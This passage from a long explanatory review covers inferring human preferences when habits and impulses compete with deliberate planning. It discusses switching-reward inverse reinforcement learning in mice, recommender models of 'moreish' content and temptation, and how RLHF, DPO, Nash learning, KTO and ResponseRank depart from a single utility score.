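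The two-stage model did no better than logistic regression in the first study and was one point ahead in the second. It had a clearer lead on the simulated people, whose rules did have thresholds. So on the real data its main advantage is that a person can read it. In the model fitted to one participant, years of life gained mattered only if the patient had no dependents, past crimes hardly mattered, and having one dependent instead of none mattered much more than having two instead of one. It predicted 78 per cent of this person's choices, compared with 76 per cent for logistic regression.

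These interpretations are plausible, but accuracy alone can't confirm them. In the first study each fact had only three possible values, so an editing rule that doesn't depend on other facts amounts to two steps in score. A large step followed by a small one could be a rough threshold or a smooth decline in how much each extra dependent matters. Cousins and colleagues knew the true rule only for the simulated people, and there the method recovered the thresholds.

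The rules also use a single utility function. Cousins and colleagues prove that their basic assumptions imply that each option has one score and that choice probabilities depend only on the difference between two scores. One assumption is that the chance of choosing A over C is determined by the chances of choosing A over B and B over C. If people choose A over B more than half the time, and B over C more than half the time, they must choose A over C even more often. The three-gamble experiment that contradicted the Luce rule also contradicts this assumption. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions describe an ideal decision process and that real choices sometimes depart from it.

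### Rewards that switch

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that a person or animal pursues the same rewards throughout. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption for mice, which may look for water when thirsty and then for somewhere to rest. Its method, SWIRL, assumes that an animal moves between hidden modes, each with its own reward function.

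The model accounts for history in two ways. The chance of changing mode depends on where the animal is, and the reward within a mode can depend on where it has just been. For example, if a port gives a drink only once per visit, the animal gets a reward for reaching it but not for staying.

SWIRL infers the modes and the rewards together, because the data don't mark when a mouse stops being thirsty. It starts with a guess at the rewards and estimates how likely the animal was to be in each mode at each moment. It then adjusts the rewards and the switching probabilities to better explain the observed movements, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. Within each mode, SWIRL assumes the animal chooses actions by the Boltzmann rule, based on their long-run value.

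Ke and colleagues first simulated an agent that alternated between seeking water and going home on a grid of 25 squares. They generated 200 paths of 500 steps and trained the method on 80 per cent of them. Only the version with both kinds of history recovered the true rewards accurately. Performance was still reasonable when they scrambled up to 30 per cent of the training data.

Ke and colleagues then used recordings of ten thirsty mice that spent seven hours in a dark maze with 127 locations. One location gave water at most once every 90 seconds. Without being given the location of the water or the entrance, the method found three modes, which they labelled water, home and explore. In the explore mode, the inferred reward for a mouse already at the water port was 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, while the reward for reaching the port from elsewhere was 0.7. This fits the 90-second wait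 between drinks. Letting rewards depend on the last three or four locations, instead of two, improved predictions further.

A second data set recorded mice moving around an empty arena as sequences of nine behaviours, such as sniffing, grooming and running. Here, making rewards depend on the previous behaviour as well as the current one made predictions worse. Ke and colleagues suspect this was because they merged repeated behaviours when preparing the data, which distorted the timing. They also suggest that the mice's behaviour may not have depended on the longer history. All versions of SWIRL still predicted the sequences better than models without rewards, which suggests that inferring the mice's objectives was useful.

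SWIRL comes closest to a learner that allows for habits, but its use of history does not model habit, because it has no stored values that could be out of date. It treats the animal as a nearly optimal planner within each mode. This was reasonable in the maze, where the mice had learned the best path to the water within an hour. If SWIRL were applied to Lena's choices while she ordered the canteen's new soup out of habit, it would probably infer a mode in which she values the soup. When she changed to curry, it would infer that she had entered a different mode, though her tastes had stayed the same.

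Kim and colleagues' method, which they fitted to pedestrians and drivers, does the opposite by keeping one reward function and letting planning vary. If Lena orders fruit in the morning and takes cake at noon, SWIRL could explain this with a fruit mode and a cake mode, while Kim and colleagues' method could explain it by her planning less far ahead at noon. Both explanations could fit equally well, but they imply different preferences. A learner that let both rewards and planning change freely would face the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

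An earlier method, from *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023), does not use history and was one of SWIRL's baselines. The newest work in this line, *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (Jha, Shi and colleagues, 2026), allows rewards to change gradually as well as switch. In mice hunting crickets, the method found a small set of objectives that the animals switched between during each hunt. In mice learning a maze with cues, it inferred rewards that changed as the animals learned.

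The maze result shows why it matters how a method treats learning, since a mouse that finds out what a cue means may behave differently even if it wants the same thing as before. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) keep the reward fixed and assume that the person is still learning how to obtain it. In one version, the person's average shortfall compared with the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero. In the other, the person's choices gradually approach those of a Boltzmann chooser who knows the best strategy. For each version, they prove either that some preference-learning algorithms have guarantees or that such guarantees are impossible.

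This is a promising way to think about habits, because experience also corrects a stored value over time. Lena's later orders of the new soup are therefore better evidence of her tastes than her earlier ones. But if the canteen changed its recipes every week, her stored values would always be out of date, and a guarantee that depends on her eventually choosing well would not apply.

### Simulating habits without inferring preferences

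Some systems model habits and planning side by side, but they only simulate a character's behaviour from its goals and habits and do not infer those goals and habits from behaviour. In the 2026 system by Bao and colleagues, for example, each habit has a cue, such as a sight, an event or a mood. The system compares the current situation with each cue, discards poor matches, and picks one of the remaining habits at random, favouring closer matches and stronger habits. Meanwhile, a language model proposes actions that would serve the character's goal, then predicts and scores the outcome of each.

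The system then combines the two scores using the arbitration weight. So when stress lowers the weight on planning, a character who would normally chop vegetables for dinner may check their phone instead.

Bao and colleagues showed 94 people pairs of behaviour sequences and asked which one looked more human. People preferred the full system to a version that only planned. When they compared the full system with records of real human behaviour, they picked the system 43.4 per cent of the time from written sequences and 46.3 per cent from videos, close to an even split. In a separate test, starting a character stressed, depleted or mentally overloaded raised the share of habitual actions from 41 to 53 per cent.

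This suggests that adding habits makes simulated behaviour more believable, but believable behaviour need not match any particular person. The system's settings also can't easily be inferred from observed choices, because it always takes the action with the highest combined score. Any choice its current settings did not predict would have zero probability. A learner would need to add some randomness, perhaps through the Luce rule. An earlier framework, *Habits and goals in synergy* (2023), also models how habits and goals together produce behaviour.

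### All three systems together

Four searches of a large preprint archive and one of the biomedical database PubMed found no learner that infers preferences through planning, habit and Pavlovian influence together. The gap Muehlhauser pointed out in 2012 therefore seems to remain, though the searches could have missed something, especially since researchers use the same words for different things. For example, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use "value system" to mean the weights someone gives to different moral values. Their method combines these weights into a single reward, and they tested it on simulated firefighters and drivers.

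Builders of preference learners have given the least attention to the Pavlovian part. The closest result, *A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models* (2018), models the response itself. Its model explains experiments on cues that signal extremely salty solutions, and allows one cue to have both attractive and unpleasant associations. The paper also argues that Pavlovian responses can draw on an up-to-date estimate of the expected reward. If so, a learner couldn't assume that only planning responds at once to a change in what someone wants.

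The pieces exist separately partly because two fields have worked on different parts of the problem. Daw and colleagues already knew that participants in the two-step task wanted money, so they could treat the values as known and estimate how much people planned. Preference learners usually assume a fixed model of how people choose and infer what they value. Evans and colleagues inferred both at once, but for biased planners rather than for several valuation systems.

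An experiment with known payoffs could test whether a learner can distinguish preferences from habits. Researchers could tell participants what each prize is worth, train habits on some of the prizes, and then change the prizes' worth. The learner would see only the participants' choices and past rewards. Checking whether it recovers each prize's current worth would be a better test than checking whether it agrees with human observers.

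## What happens when a recommender system models a user in two minds?

A video app records every tap and every second of viewing, but it can't directly measure what each choice was worth to the person, as a researcher can by setting the prizes in an experiment. Most platforms use engagement as a substitute. Stanford (2026) describes a feed algorithm that estimates how likely users are to follow a creator, keep reading, repost or reply, and treats these estimates as a measure of their interests.

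Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy can still make them worse off if it infers what they want from what they do. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may love crisps, or may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

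### A session in two phases

Suppose Lena scrolls through short videos after lunch. While she is still interested, each video is worth v on average to her deliberate system, and it takes up time she could have spent on something worth W. After each video, she still wants more with probability q. Once she has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to her.

The user's impulsive system reacts to each video as it plays. With probability p, the video appeals to this system and she goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the deliberate system decides. It also decides whether to open the app, taking into account the videos she would watch on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content and q its span. They label the two systems 1 and 2 but don't claim that they match the systems psychologists describe, and neither corresponds closely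 to planning or habit.

The first phase of a session lasts until Lena has had enough. On average this takes 1/(1 − q) videos, each with a net gain of v − W. In the second phase only impulse keeps her there, for an average of p/(1 − p) videos that each cost her W. If she opens the app, the expected session length T and the expected utility S to her deliberate system are therefore

$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

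If the expected utility would be negative, she stays away and both are zero. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, raising p has this effect:

| Moreishness p | Videos per session | Utility to Lena |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

At p = 0.9, a visit would last 11 videos and leave her 5 worse off, so she doesn't visit. If a platform raised p in small steps, her sessions would triple in length before she stopped visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility. They suggest this could explain why people who quit a platform "cold turkey" are often among its heaviest users.

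Some appeal to impulse can be good for Lena, because exciting videos may also be better. If v = 3 + 2p, she would be best off at p = 0.5, with a utility of 5. Her sessions would be longest at a p of about 0.88, where she would watch 9.5 videos on average and have a utility of about zero.

### Why session length is ambiguous

Suppose two feeds both have v = 3 and W = 1. Feed A has p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, and feed B has p = 0.5 and q = 0.8. Lena averages six videos per session on either feed, but feed A is worth 0 to her and feed B is worth 9. Session length depends on two random durations, one governed by p and the other by q. Swapping p and q doesn't change the probability of any session length, so even an unlimited record of her session lengths would not show which feed she has. Suleymanov's AI agent posed a similar problem, since swapping its preferences with its user's could leave its choices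 unchanged.

A short survey after each session could separate the feeds. If Lena's answers reflected her deliberate system's utility, their averages would look like this:

| Session length | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 videos | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 10 videos | −2.3 | 15.3 |

Her long sessions are mostly ones where she got stuck on feed A, but ones where she stayed interested on feed B. Platforms get far fewer survey answers than clicks, but Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a platform could use the answers only to learn which types of content engagement is a good guide for, and then rely on the plentiful engagement data for those types.

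The platform could also ask Lena how many videos she had wanted to watch. If she wanted two and watched six, the four extra videos equal p/(1 − p), so p is 0.8. Eliminating unwanted videos would be the wrong target, though, because someone who never opens the app has none, and in the example where exciting videos are also better, Lena is best off watching one unwanted video per session on average.

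Another clue is which users stop visiting. Suppose the time each video takes would be worth 1 to half of a platform's users if they spent it elsewhere, and 1.5 to the other half. With v = 3 and q = 0.5, everyone visits at p = 0.5 and watches three videos. At p = 0.8, the second half stay away and the rest watch six each. The average session doubles, but total viewing stays the same because the platform has lost half its users.

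Changes to the interface can also provide evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a suggested break as an item that has little value and little appeal to impulse but doesn't use up the person's interest. Suppose a break replaces one video in five at random, takes as long as a video and is worth nothing in itself. On feed A, Lena would watch 3.4 videos instead of 6, and her utility would rise from 0 to 1.7. On feed B, she would watch 5.5 and her utility would fall from 9 to 8.1. A large drop in viewing after the platform adds breaks therefore suggests that impulse was keeping people watching. Similarly, if autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

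This reasoning assumes that the rest of the feed stays the same, which may not hold on a real platform. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized experiment with a content moderation campaign meant to promote social good. The recommender learned from how people behaved during the campaign and changed what it showed them, and the platform became more engaging as a result. A platform testing breaks would need to check whether its recommender had adapted in the same way.

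### When maximizing engagement does little harm

In this model, more engaging content can give users less utility for two reasons. It may be more moreish, or it may hold their interest for longer while giving them less per item. The second can happen without an impulsive system. Suppose a short set of repair tutorials has v = 3 and q = 0.5, so Lena watches two videos and gains 4. A drawn-out set with v = 1.5 and q = 0.8 holds her for five videos, but she gains only 2.5.

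Maximizing engagement is nearly harmless if the platform can rule out both problems, meaning that no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value per item. Kleinberg and colleagues prove a limit on the loss. If p never exceeds a and every v is within b of some typical value v₀, the user loses at most

$$2b\,E[T^*] + \frac{a(v_0+b)}{1-a}$$

where E[T*] is the average session length on the feed that would be best for the user. With a = 0.1, b = 0.1, v₀ = 3 and an average of two videos on the best feed, the loss is at most 0.74, while the best feed is worth about 4. This might describe a library of recipes or lectures. A platform whose videos range widely in both value and moreishness gets no such protection, and the platform can't observe either quantity directly.

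### Recommending what someone will choose

Kleinberg and colleagues mostly diagnose the problem. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, propose a recommender to deal with it. In their model every option has an enrichment value, which is what it is really worth to the user, and a temptation value, which is its immediate pull. The user picks the option with the highest choice score,

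$$\lambda \times \text{enrichment} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{temptation}$$

where λ is the weight on enrichment. The options always include something outside the platform. One of the researchers once ordered a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, and returned it unwatched four months later. They finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

Suppose Lena has λ = 0.25 and the app could offer her these:

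| Video | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious documentary | 10 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cat videos | 2 | 10 | 8 |

If she would otherwise spend the evening gambling online (enrichment 0, temptation 7, score 5.25), she will gamble even if the app recommends the documentary. The science show is the best recommendation, since she will watch it and gain 6. But if she would otherwise revise for an exam (enrichment 9, temptation 3, score 4.5), the documentary is the best recommendation, because she will skip it, revise and gain 9. If the app assigns equal probability to the two alternatives, recommending the documentary gives her an average gain of 4.5, compared with 6 for the science show and 2 for the cat videos, so it should suggest the science show.

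Adding a recommendation can therefore do harm, which is impossible in a standard model. If the app shows all three videos, Lena picks the cats. Kleinberg and colleagues find a related effect when users choose from a row of thumbnails. If each thumbnail has a 20 per cent chance of triggering an impulse, a row of five has a 67 per cent chance of triggering at least one.

Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy over many rounds is to recommend, in each round, the available item with the highest expected enrichment, taking into account what the user would do instead. The proof assumes that the platform knows everything except which outside option the user has in each round. To estimate enrichment and temptation in practice, they combine choices with ratings, assuming that people give more weight to enrichment when rating items than when choosing them. If Lena's weight on enrichment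 is 0.25 for choices and 0.75 for ratings, then a choice score of 8 and a rating score of 4 imply an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 10, which are the values for the cat videos.

The assumption about ratings also lets the learner distinguish enrichment from temptation. Without it, swapping the two labels and adjusting the weights to match would fit the same choices and ratings equally well. The platform also needs to know how enriching people's outside options are on average, and Anwar and colleagues suggest using brief surveys to find out.

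They simulated 1,000 users choosing among 250 items over 50 rounds. Their method gave users more enrichment than recommending by clicks, by ratings, by enrichment alone or by temptation alone, even when it had to estimate the values from past data. When the items on the platform were better for users than the alternatives, recommending by clicks beat recommending by ratings, because it at least kept people away from something worse.

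They also used MovieLens, a data set of 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 people. MovieLens doesn't record which films people were offered and turned down, so the researchers simulated the offers. They fitted their model on the assumption that temptation doesn't affect ratings, then tested the recommenders on users simulated from the fitted model. Their method again performed best, but this shows little about real viewers because the simulated users followed the model by construction.

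### What users can do for themselves

A person who knows that their feed responds to engagement might try to train it. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how far ahead they have to think for this to be worthwhile. In the model, the person's deliberate system decides whether to accept a recommendation, and their impulsive system decides how long they stay. The algorithm's objective is long stays, and it uses each acceptance or refusal to update its estimate of the person's type.

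In an example based on one of Shirali's, Lena wants calm music while she works, worth 10 to her each time. The app prefers to play her favourite singer, who is worth only 8 while she is working but keeps her listening twice as long. If enough users are like Lena, they can get calm music as the default by refusing the singer often enough. Otherwise, the app starts with the singer, and she has to refuse in order to stand out. Refusing costs her 8 now and gains her 2 on every later recommendation, so she has to look at least five recommendations ahead, counting the current one. The general condition is

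$$\tau > \frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

where τ is the number of recommendations she effectively looks ahead, r_b is the value of what she wants and r_a is the value of the tempting alternative. If the singer were worth only 5 to her, she would have to look just two ahead. Someone who doesn't look far enough ahead accepts the singer every time, and the loss keeps growing.

A small button for showing disinterest reduces the burden, even though pressing it takes some effort. If that effort counts as a loss of 1 for Lena, she can press the button every time the singer comes up and still listen on just under half of those occasions. Showing the app her preference then means losing about 5 up front instead of 8, and she has to look only 3.5 recommendations ahead. The effort makes the signal believable, because users who really want the singer have no reason to press the button. Shirali tests none of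 this on people, and assumes that users know how much they value each item and that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves.

### Evidence from people and platforms

The most direct proposal for using platform data is *System-2 Recommenders*, by Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta (2024), which ignores session length and looks at when the user comes back. In their model, each session temporarily raises the rate at which the user returns. The part of the increase due to impulse fades quickly, while the part due to utility lasts longer. In their simulations, the impulsive part typically fell to about 2 per cent of its initial level in the time the utility part took to fall to 37 per cent. This is a more flexible account of participation than Kleinberg and colleagues', in which people either visit or stay away.

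Agarwal and colleagues prove that the timing of return visits is enough to recover both impulse and utility, provided that they fade at different rates. In simulations, recommending by the recovered utility achieved the highest utility possible. Recommending by a mixture of the two, a stand-in for engagement, achieved only about half as much when impulse and utility were even slightly opposed. When both faded at the same rate, the estimates of what the user wanted were very poor.

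They say nobody has yet tested the model in the real world. Their experiment on fading rates used about a million simulated sessions for a single user, which would take 280 years to collect from someone who opened an app ten times a day. They suggest pooling the records of people who behave alike, but that could make disagreement between those people look like conflict within each of them. The proof also requires that what the platform shows doesn't depend on when the user visited before, whereas real recommenders constantly adapt to past visits. The model also leaves out long-term addiction, where someone keeps returning even though the visits do them no good.

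*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) simulates users with a model from neuroscience that takes a weighted sum of planned and stored values. An ordinary recommender that maximized engagement made most users addicted if most of the content was addictive for them. Adding a second module that earned a reward when users avoided content and a penalty when they used it for too long reduced addiction, but many users eventually left altogether. Updating both modules after every interaction led more users to alternate between social media and healthy activities. However, the recommender doesn't infer what anyone values, because its designers decided in advance that long sessions are bad.

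Studies of real people show that engagement and stated preferences differ. In a preregistered analysis, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first. The engagement-based ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to opposing groups, and users said these posts made them feel worse. Users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm picked. An earlier study by Milkman and colleagues, cited by Anwar and colleagues, found that customers of an online DVD rental service watched films in a different order from the one in which they had queued them.

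Northwestern (2026) reports a two-month experiment with three feeds. One ranked posts by engagement, one by recency, and one by a formula that put toxic posts and posts from very frequent posters lower. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before, which suggests that some of what drives engagement adds little enjoyment.

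These results fit a model with two systems, but none of the experiments estimated p, q or a weight on temptation. A person might reply to a hostile post because they think it deserves an answer, or say in a survey that they dislike such posts because that seems respectable. The experiment Northwestern reports lasted only two months, and an effect on return visits may take longer to appear. The trial of *Compass* (2026), a tool that prompts people to reflect on their preferences while they watch short videos, ran for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days.

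Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments that count against their basic model. People who agreed to stop using social media were no less happy, and some were happier. In the model, the deliberate system opens the app only if it expects to gain from the visit, and it estimates the gain correctly, so taking the app away should never make anyone better off. The people who became happier may have misjudged what their visits were worth, or opened the app on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues allow for something like an impulsive visit when a friend shares a video through another app, so that the viewer never decides to visit the platform.

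### Do the models decide in advance which self is right?

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the impulsive system affects how long Lena stays, but its enjoyment doesn't count toward her utility. They acknowledge that one could describe the person as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, and say that they treat the deliberate set as the actual one. This choice strongly affects the results. At p = 0.8, Lena watches an average of four videos after she has had enough. Each lowers her utility by 1, leaving it at 0. If each of those videos also gave her 0.5 of enjoyment that counted, her utility would be 2. If each gave her 1 or more, longer sessions on this feed would never make her worse off.

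Anwar and colleagues reply that any recommender has to serve one self or the other. A platform that maximizes engagement serves the one that gives in to temptation, so it isn't neutral either. They also say their approach imposes no moral standard, because "enrichment" can mean whatever the user really wants. Milli and colleagues raised the possibility that users would still prefer divisive or hostile posts after reflection, so a recommender that serves the deliberate self could still show many of them.

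Measuring enrichment introduces bias, even though its definition is neutral. If Lena rates documentaries highly because she would like to be the kind of person who watches them, the learner will count them as enrichment. It will also label the cat videos she loves as temptation, even if they are what she needs after a hard day.

Anwar and colleagues also suggest letting users choose between their recommender and one that maximizes engagement. They argue that users would always choose theirs because it serves the self that makes the choice. This is true by definition within the model, so it can't justify the model. But a platform could test it by offering the choice at different moments. Lena might pick the enriching feed on a Sunday evening and switch to the engaging one halfway through a session on Monday. The platform would still have to decide which choice to act on.

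## How far has the training of language models moved beyond a single utility?

Developers train chatbots largely on raters' choices between two answers, whereas recommender systems learn mostly from what people do on a platform. Because developers design the rating task, they could also collect response times, repeated judgments or rankings. Most training methods still reduce the comparisons to one score per answer.

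Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe the standard procedure in more detail. Before collecting comparisons, developers fine-tune a language model on good example answers. They usually build the reward model from a copy of it, with an extra layer that outputs one number, r. For each comparison, training adjusts the network to reduce

$$-\log \sigma\left(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

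which makes the raters' choices as likely as possible under the Bradley-Terry model. Finally, they tune the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model. If κ is the strength of the penalty, the best chatbot gives answer y with probability

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\kappa}$$

where π_ref(y) is the probability that the fine-tuned model gives that answer. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, which gives A a lead of 0.41. If the fine-tuned model gave the two equally often and κ is 0.1, the tuned chatbot gives A 98 per cent of the time. A modest majority in the labels can therefore become almost fixed behaviour.

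Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It uses the same formula in reverse, treating κ log(π/π_ref) as the score, so it still relies on a single utility function.

Several newer methods change only the randomness around the score. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) divides the score gap between two answers by a positive scale specific to that pair, which can make a choice look more or less certain but can't change which answer the model favours. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each answer a probability for every rating on a fixed scale, so the distribution for an answer that some raters love and others hate can have two peaks. This improved accuracy on reward-model benchmarks by 2.9 to 7.4 per cent, but the method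 treats the two answers' ratings as independent, so it can't represent a mood that affects how a rater sees both.

### When no set of scores fits

Raters can each be consistent and still, as a group, make choices that no set of scores can explain. In an example adapted from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023), a chatbot can give a brief, a detailed or a friendly answer. Of its raters, 30 per cent prefer detailed to brief, 35 per cent prefer brief to friendly, and 35 per cent prefer friendly to detailed. Each group is indifferent between the answers in the other two pairs and picks at random.

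Together, the raters prefer detailed to brief, brief to friendly, and friendly to detailed. Bradley-Terry training cannot reproduce this cycle, so it finds the closest fit, which depends on how often raters compare each pair. Pukdee and colleagues measure closeness by KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The table shows the result for this example, in percentages.

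| Comparison | Real choices | Model, all pairs equally common | Model, detailed against brief ten times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed over brief | 65 | 48 | 63 |
| Brief over friendly | 67.5 | 51 | 44 |
| Friendly over detailed | 67.5 | 51 | 44 |

When raters compare each pair equally often, the model ranks brief first, friendly second and detailed last. When they see the first pair ten times as often, the ranking reverses, although nobody's preferences have changed.

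The first of these rankings is a Borda count, which orders answers by their average share of wins. The brief answer wins 51.25 per cent of its comparisons, the friendly one 50 per cent and the detailed one 48.75 per cent. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO ranks answers by Borda count when raters have different preferences, and that nobody can learn the raters' average reward from anonymous comparisons.

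A Bradley-Terry model can fit preference data well even if nobody has a single utility function. Pukdee and colleagues prove that its scores fit perfectly whenever someone draws the winning answers from one source and the losing answers from another, independently of each other. For example, a developer might pair answers from a strong model with answers from a weak one. An answer's score is then the natural logarithm of how many times as often the strong model produces it as the weak one does. If the strong model gives an answer 30 per cent of the time and the weak one 10 per cent, its score is log 3, or about 1.1, whether or not any person likes it.

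### Dropping the score

Munos and colleagues avoid the problem by training a preference model that looks at two answers together and predicts which one a randomly chosen person would choose. It can reproduce the real choices in the table, including the cycle. Its predictions also depend less than a reward model's on which pairs the raters compared.

Instead of scoring answers, Munos and colleagues look for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat more than half the time, known in game theory as a Nash equilibrium. In the example, this mixture gives the brief and detailed answers 35 per cent of the time each and the friendly one 30 per cent. Ordinary training with a weak penalty would nearly always give the brief answer because its score is slightly higher, even though raters prefer the detailed answer to it 65 per cent of the time.

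Munos and colleagues tested the idea on summarizing text, with another language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. Their best version won 60 per cent of comparisons against a chatbot they had trained with a reward model, while their worst won 15 per cent. They warn that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two approaches rely on different learned models, and say they didn't intend to show that either is superior. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) has since introduced a more stable version and applied it to language models.

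This method relaxes the assumption of a single utility more than the others here, but it predicts choices without modelling what produced them, so it doesn't add a second valuation system. A single system can also produce cyclical preferences. Suppose one noisy process rates answer A as 2, 4 or 9, answer B as 1, 6 or 8, and answer C as 3, 5 or 7, each with equal probability. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. Munos and colleagues mostly have disagreement between people in mind, and point out that a population can have cyclical preferences even if none of its members do.

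### A loss function from behavioural economics

KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, has the clearest link to the psychology of choice. It draws on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. In that theory, people judge an outcome z as a gain or a loss from a reference point z₀. Its value to a typical person is

$$v(z) = \begin{cases} (z-z_0)^{0.88} & \text{if } z \ge z_0 \\ -2.25\,(z_0-z)^{0.88} & \text{if } z < z_0 \end{cases}$$

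A gain of $100 is worth about 58 and a loss of $100 about −129, so losses count for more than gains. Each extra dollar also matters a little less than the one before. A second part of the theory describes how people distort probabilities, for example by overestimating the chance of rare events.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, adapted this to train a language model on single answers that someone has marked as good or bad, without any comparisons. Here the outcome r is the logarithm of how much more likely the chatbot is to give the answer than the fine-tuned model was. The values are

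$$v_{\text{good}} = \lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(r - z_0)), \qquad v_{\text{bad}} = \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))$$

and training tries to make the average value as high as possible. β sets how steep the curve is, and λ_D and λ_U are the weights on good and bad answers. The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the chatbot and the fine-tuned model. In practice, the method estimates it by pairing questions with answers to other questions.

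Suppose β is 0.1 and both weights are 1. Raising r for a good answer from the reference point to 10 above it increases the answer's value from 0.5 to 0.73. Raising r by another 10 adds only 0.15. For a bad answer, the first increase of 10 lowers the value from 0.5 to 0.27, a change of the same size. So KTO keeps the reference point and the diminishing effect of larger changes, but by default it has no loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues also left out the distortion of probabilities, because people don't see the probabilities of a chatbot's answers. They replaced the original curve because its exponent made training unstable.

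KTO works well as a training method. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained the same model with several versions of the loss and tested each version on grade-school maths problems (GSM8K) and hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Training method | Maths | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
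| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with a straight line for the curve | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO with half the weight on good answers | 47.0 | 30.5 |

The last version, which counts a bad answer twice as much as a good one, comes closest to human loss aversion, and it performed much worse than standard KTO. For most tasks, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good answers 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones, roughly the opposite of loss aversion. The feedback in this test was also synthetic, so the gains aren't evidence that the loss matches how human raters think.

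A more likely explanation is that the flat ends of the curve make training nearly ignore examples that are very hard or very easy to learn, and many of the hard ones may be mislabelled. KTO also needs fewer good answers, which are the scarcer data. A 7-billion-parameter model did better with KTO than with DPO even after the researchers threw away 90 per cent of the good answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves say that a value function for money gambles almost certainly differs from how people judge text. Developers still use KTO, for example in *MR-Align* (2025), which trains models to be more factual.

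KTO does not require feedback to come as comparisons, and it changes the curve from score to value, but it still gives each answer one score. Even the full version of prospect theory would give each rater one value function with an unusual shape, and it does not model habits or impulses that compete with a plan.

### Response times as a measure of strength

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses signals such as response time to estimate how strongly a rater prefers one answer to another. Because some people respond faster than others, the method compares response times only within a group of similar judgments, such as those by one rater.

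Suppose a rater takes 2 seconds to choose a correct answer over nonsense and 9 seconds to choose between two decent answers. ResponseRank ranks the faster comparison first and the slower one second, followed by a third item with a fixed strength of 0. It then applies the Luce rule to the choice of the top item, and again to the choice between the remaining two. If the score gaps are 2 for the fast comparison and 0.5 for the slow one, the observed ranking has a probability of 46 per cent. If the gaps are reversed, the probability is 14 per cent. Training therefore favours the first set of scores, whereas Bradley-Terry training would give both sets the same likelihood. With only one comparison in a group, the method is identical to Bradley-Terry.

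In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank matched the performance of Bradley-Terry training while using 61 to 83 per cent of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues then tried it on MultiPref, a set of real comparisons by 227 crowdworkers with four judgments for each pair of answers. Response times did not work well here, perhaps because the workers also had to rate and explain their choices, which made the times harder to interpret. Using the workers' own statements of whether a preference was slight or clear raised the score on a separate benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

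Only using agreement among the four workers as the signal produced a clear gain, of 3 points. This method matched ordinary training with about 30 per cent fewer comparisons. But agreement measures how much people differ from one another, so this result is not evidence of how strong any one person's preference is.

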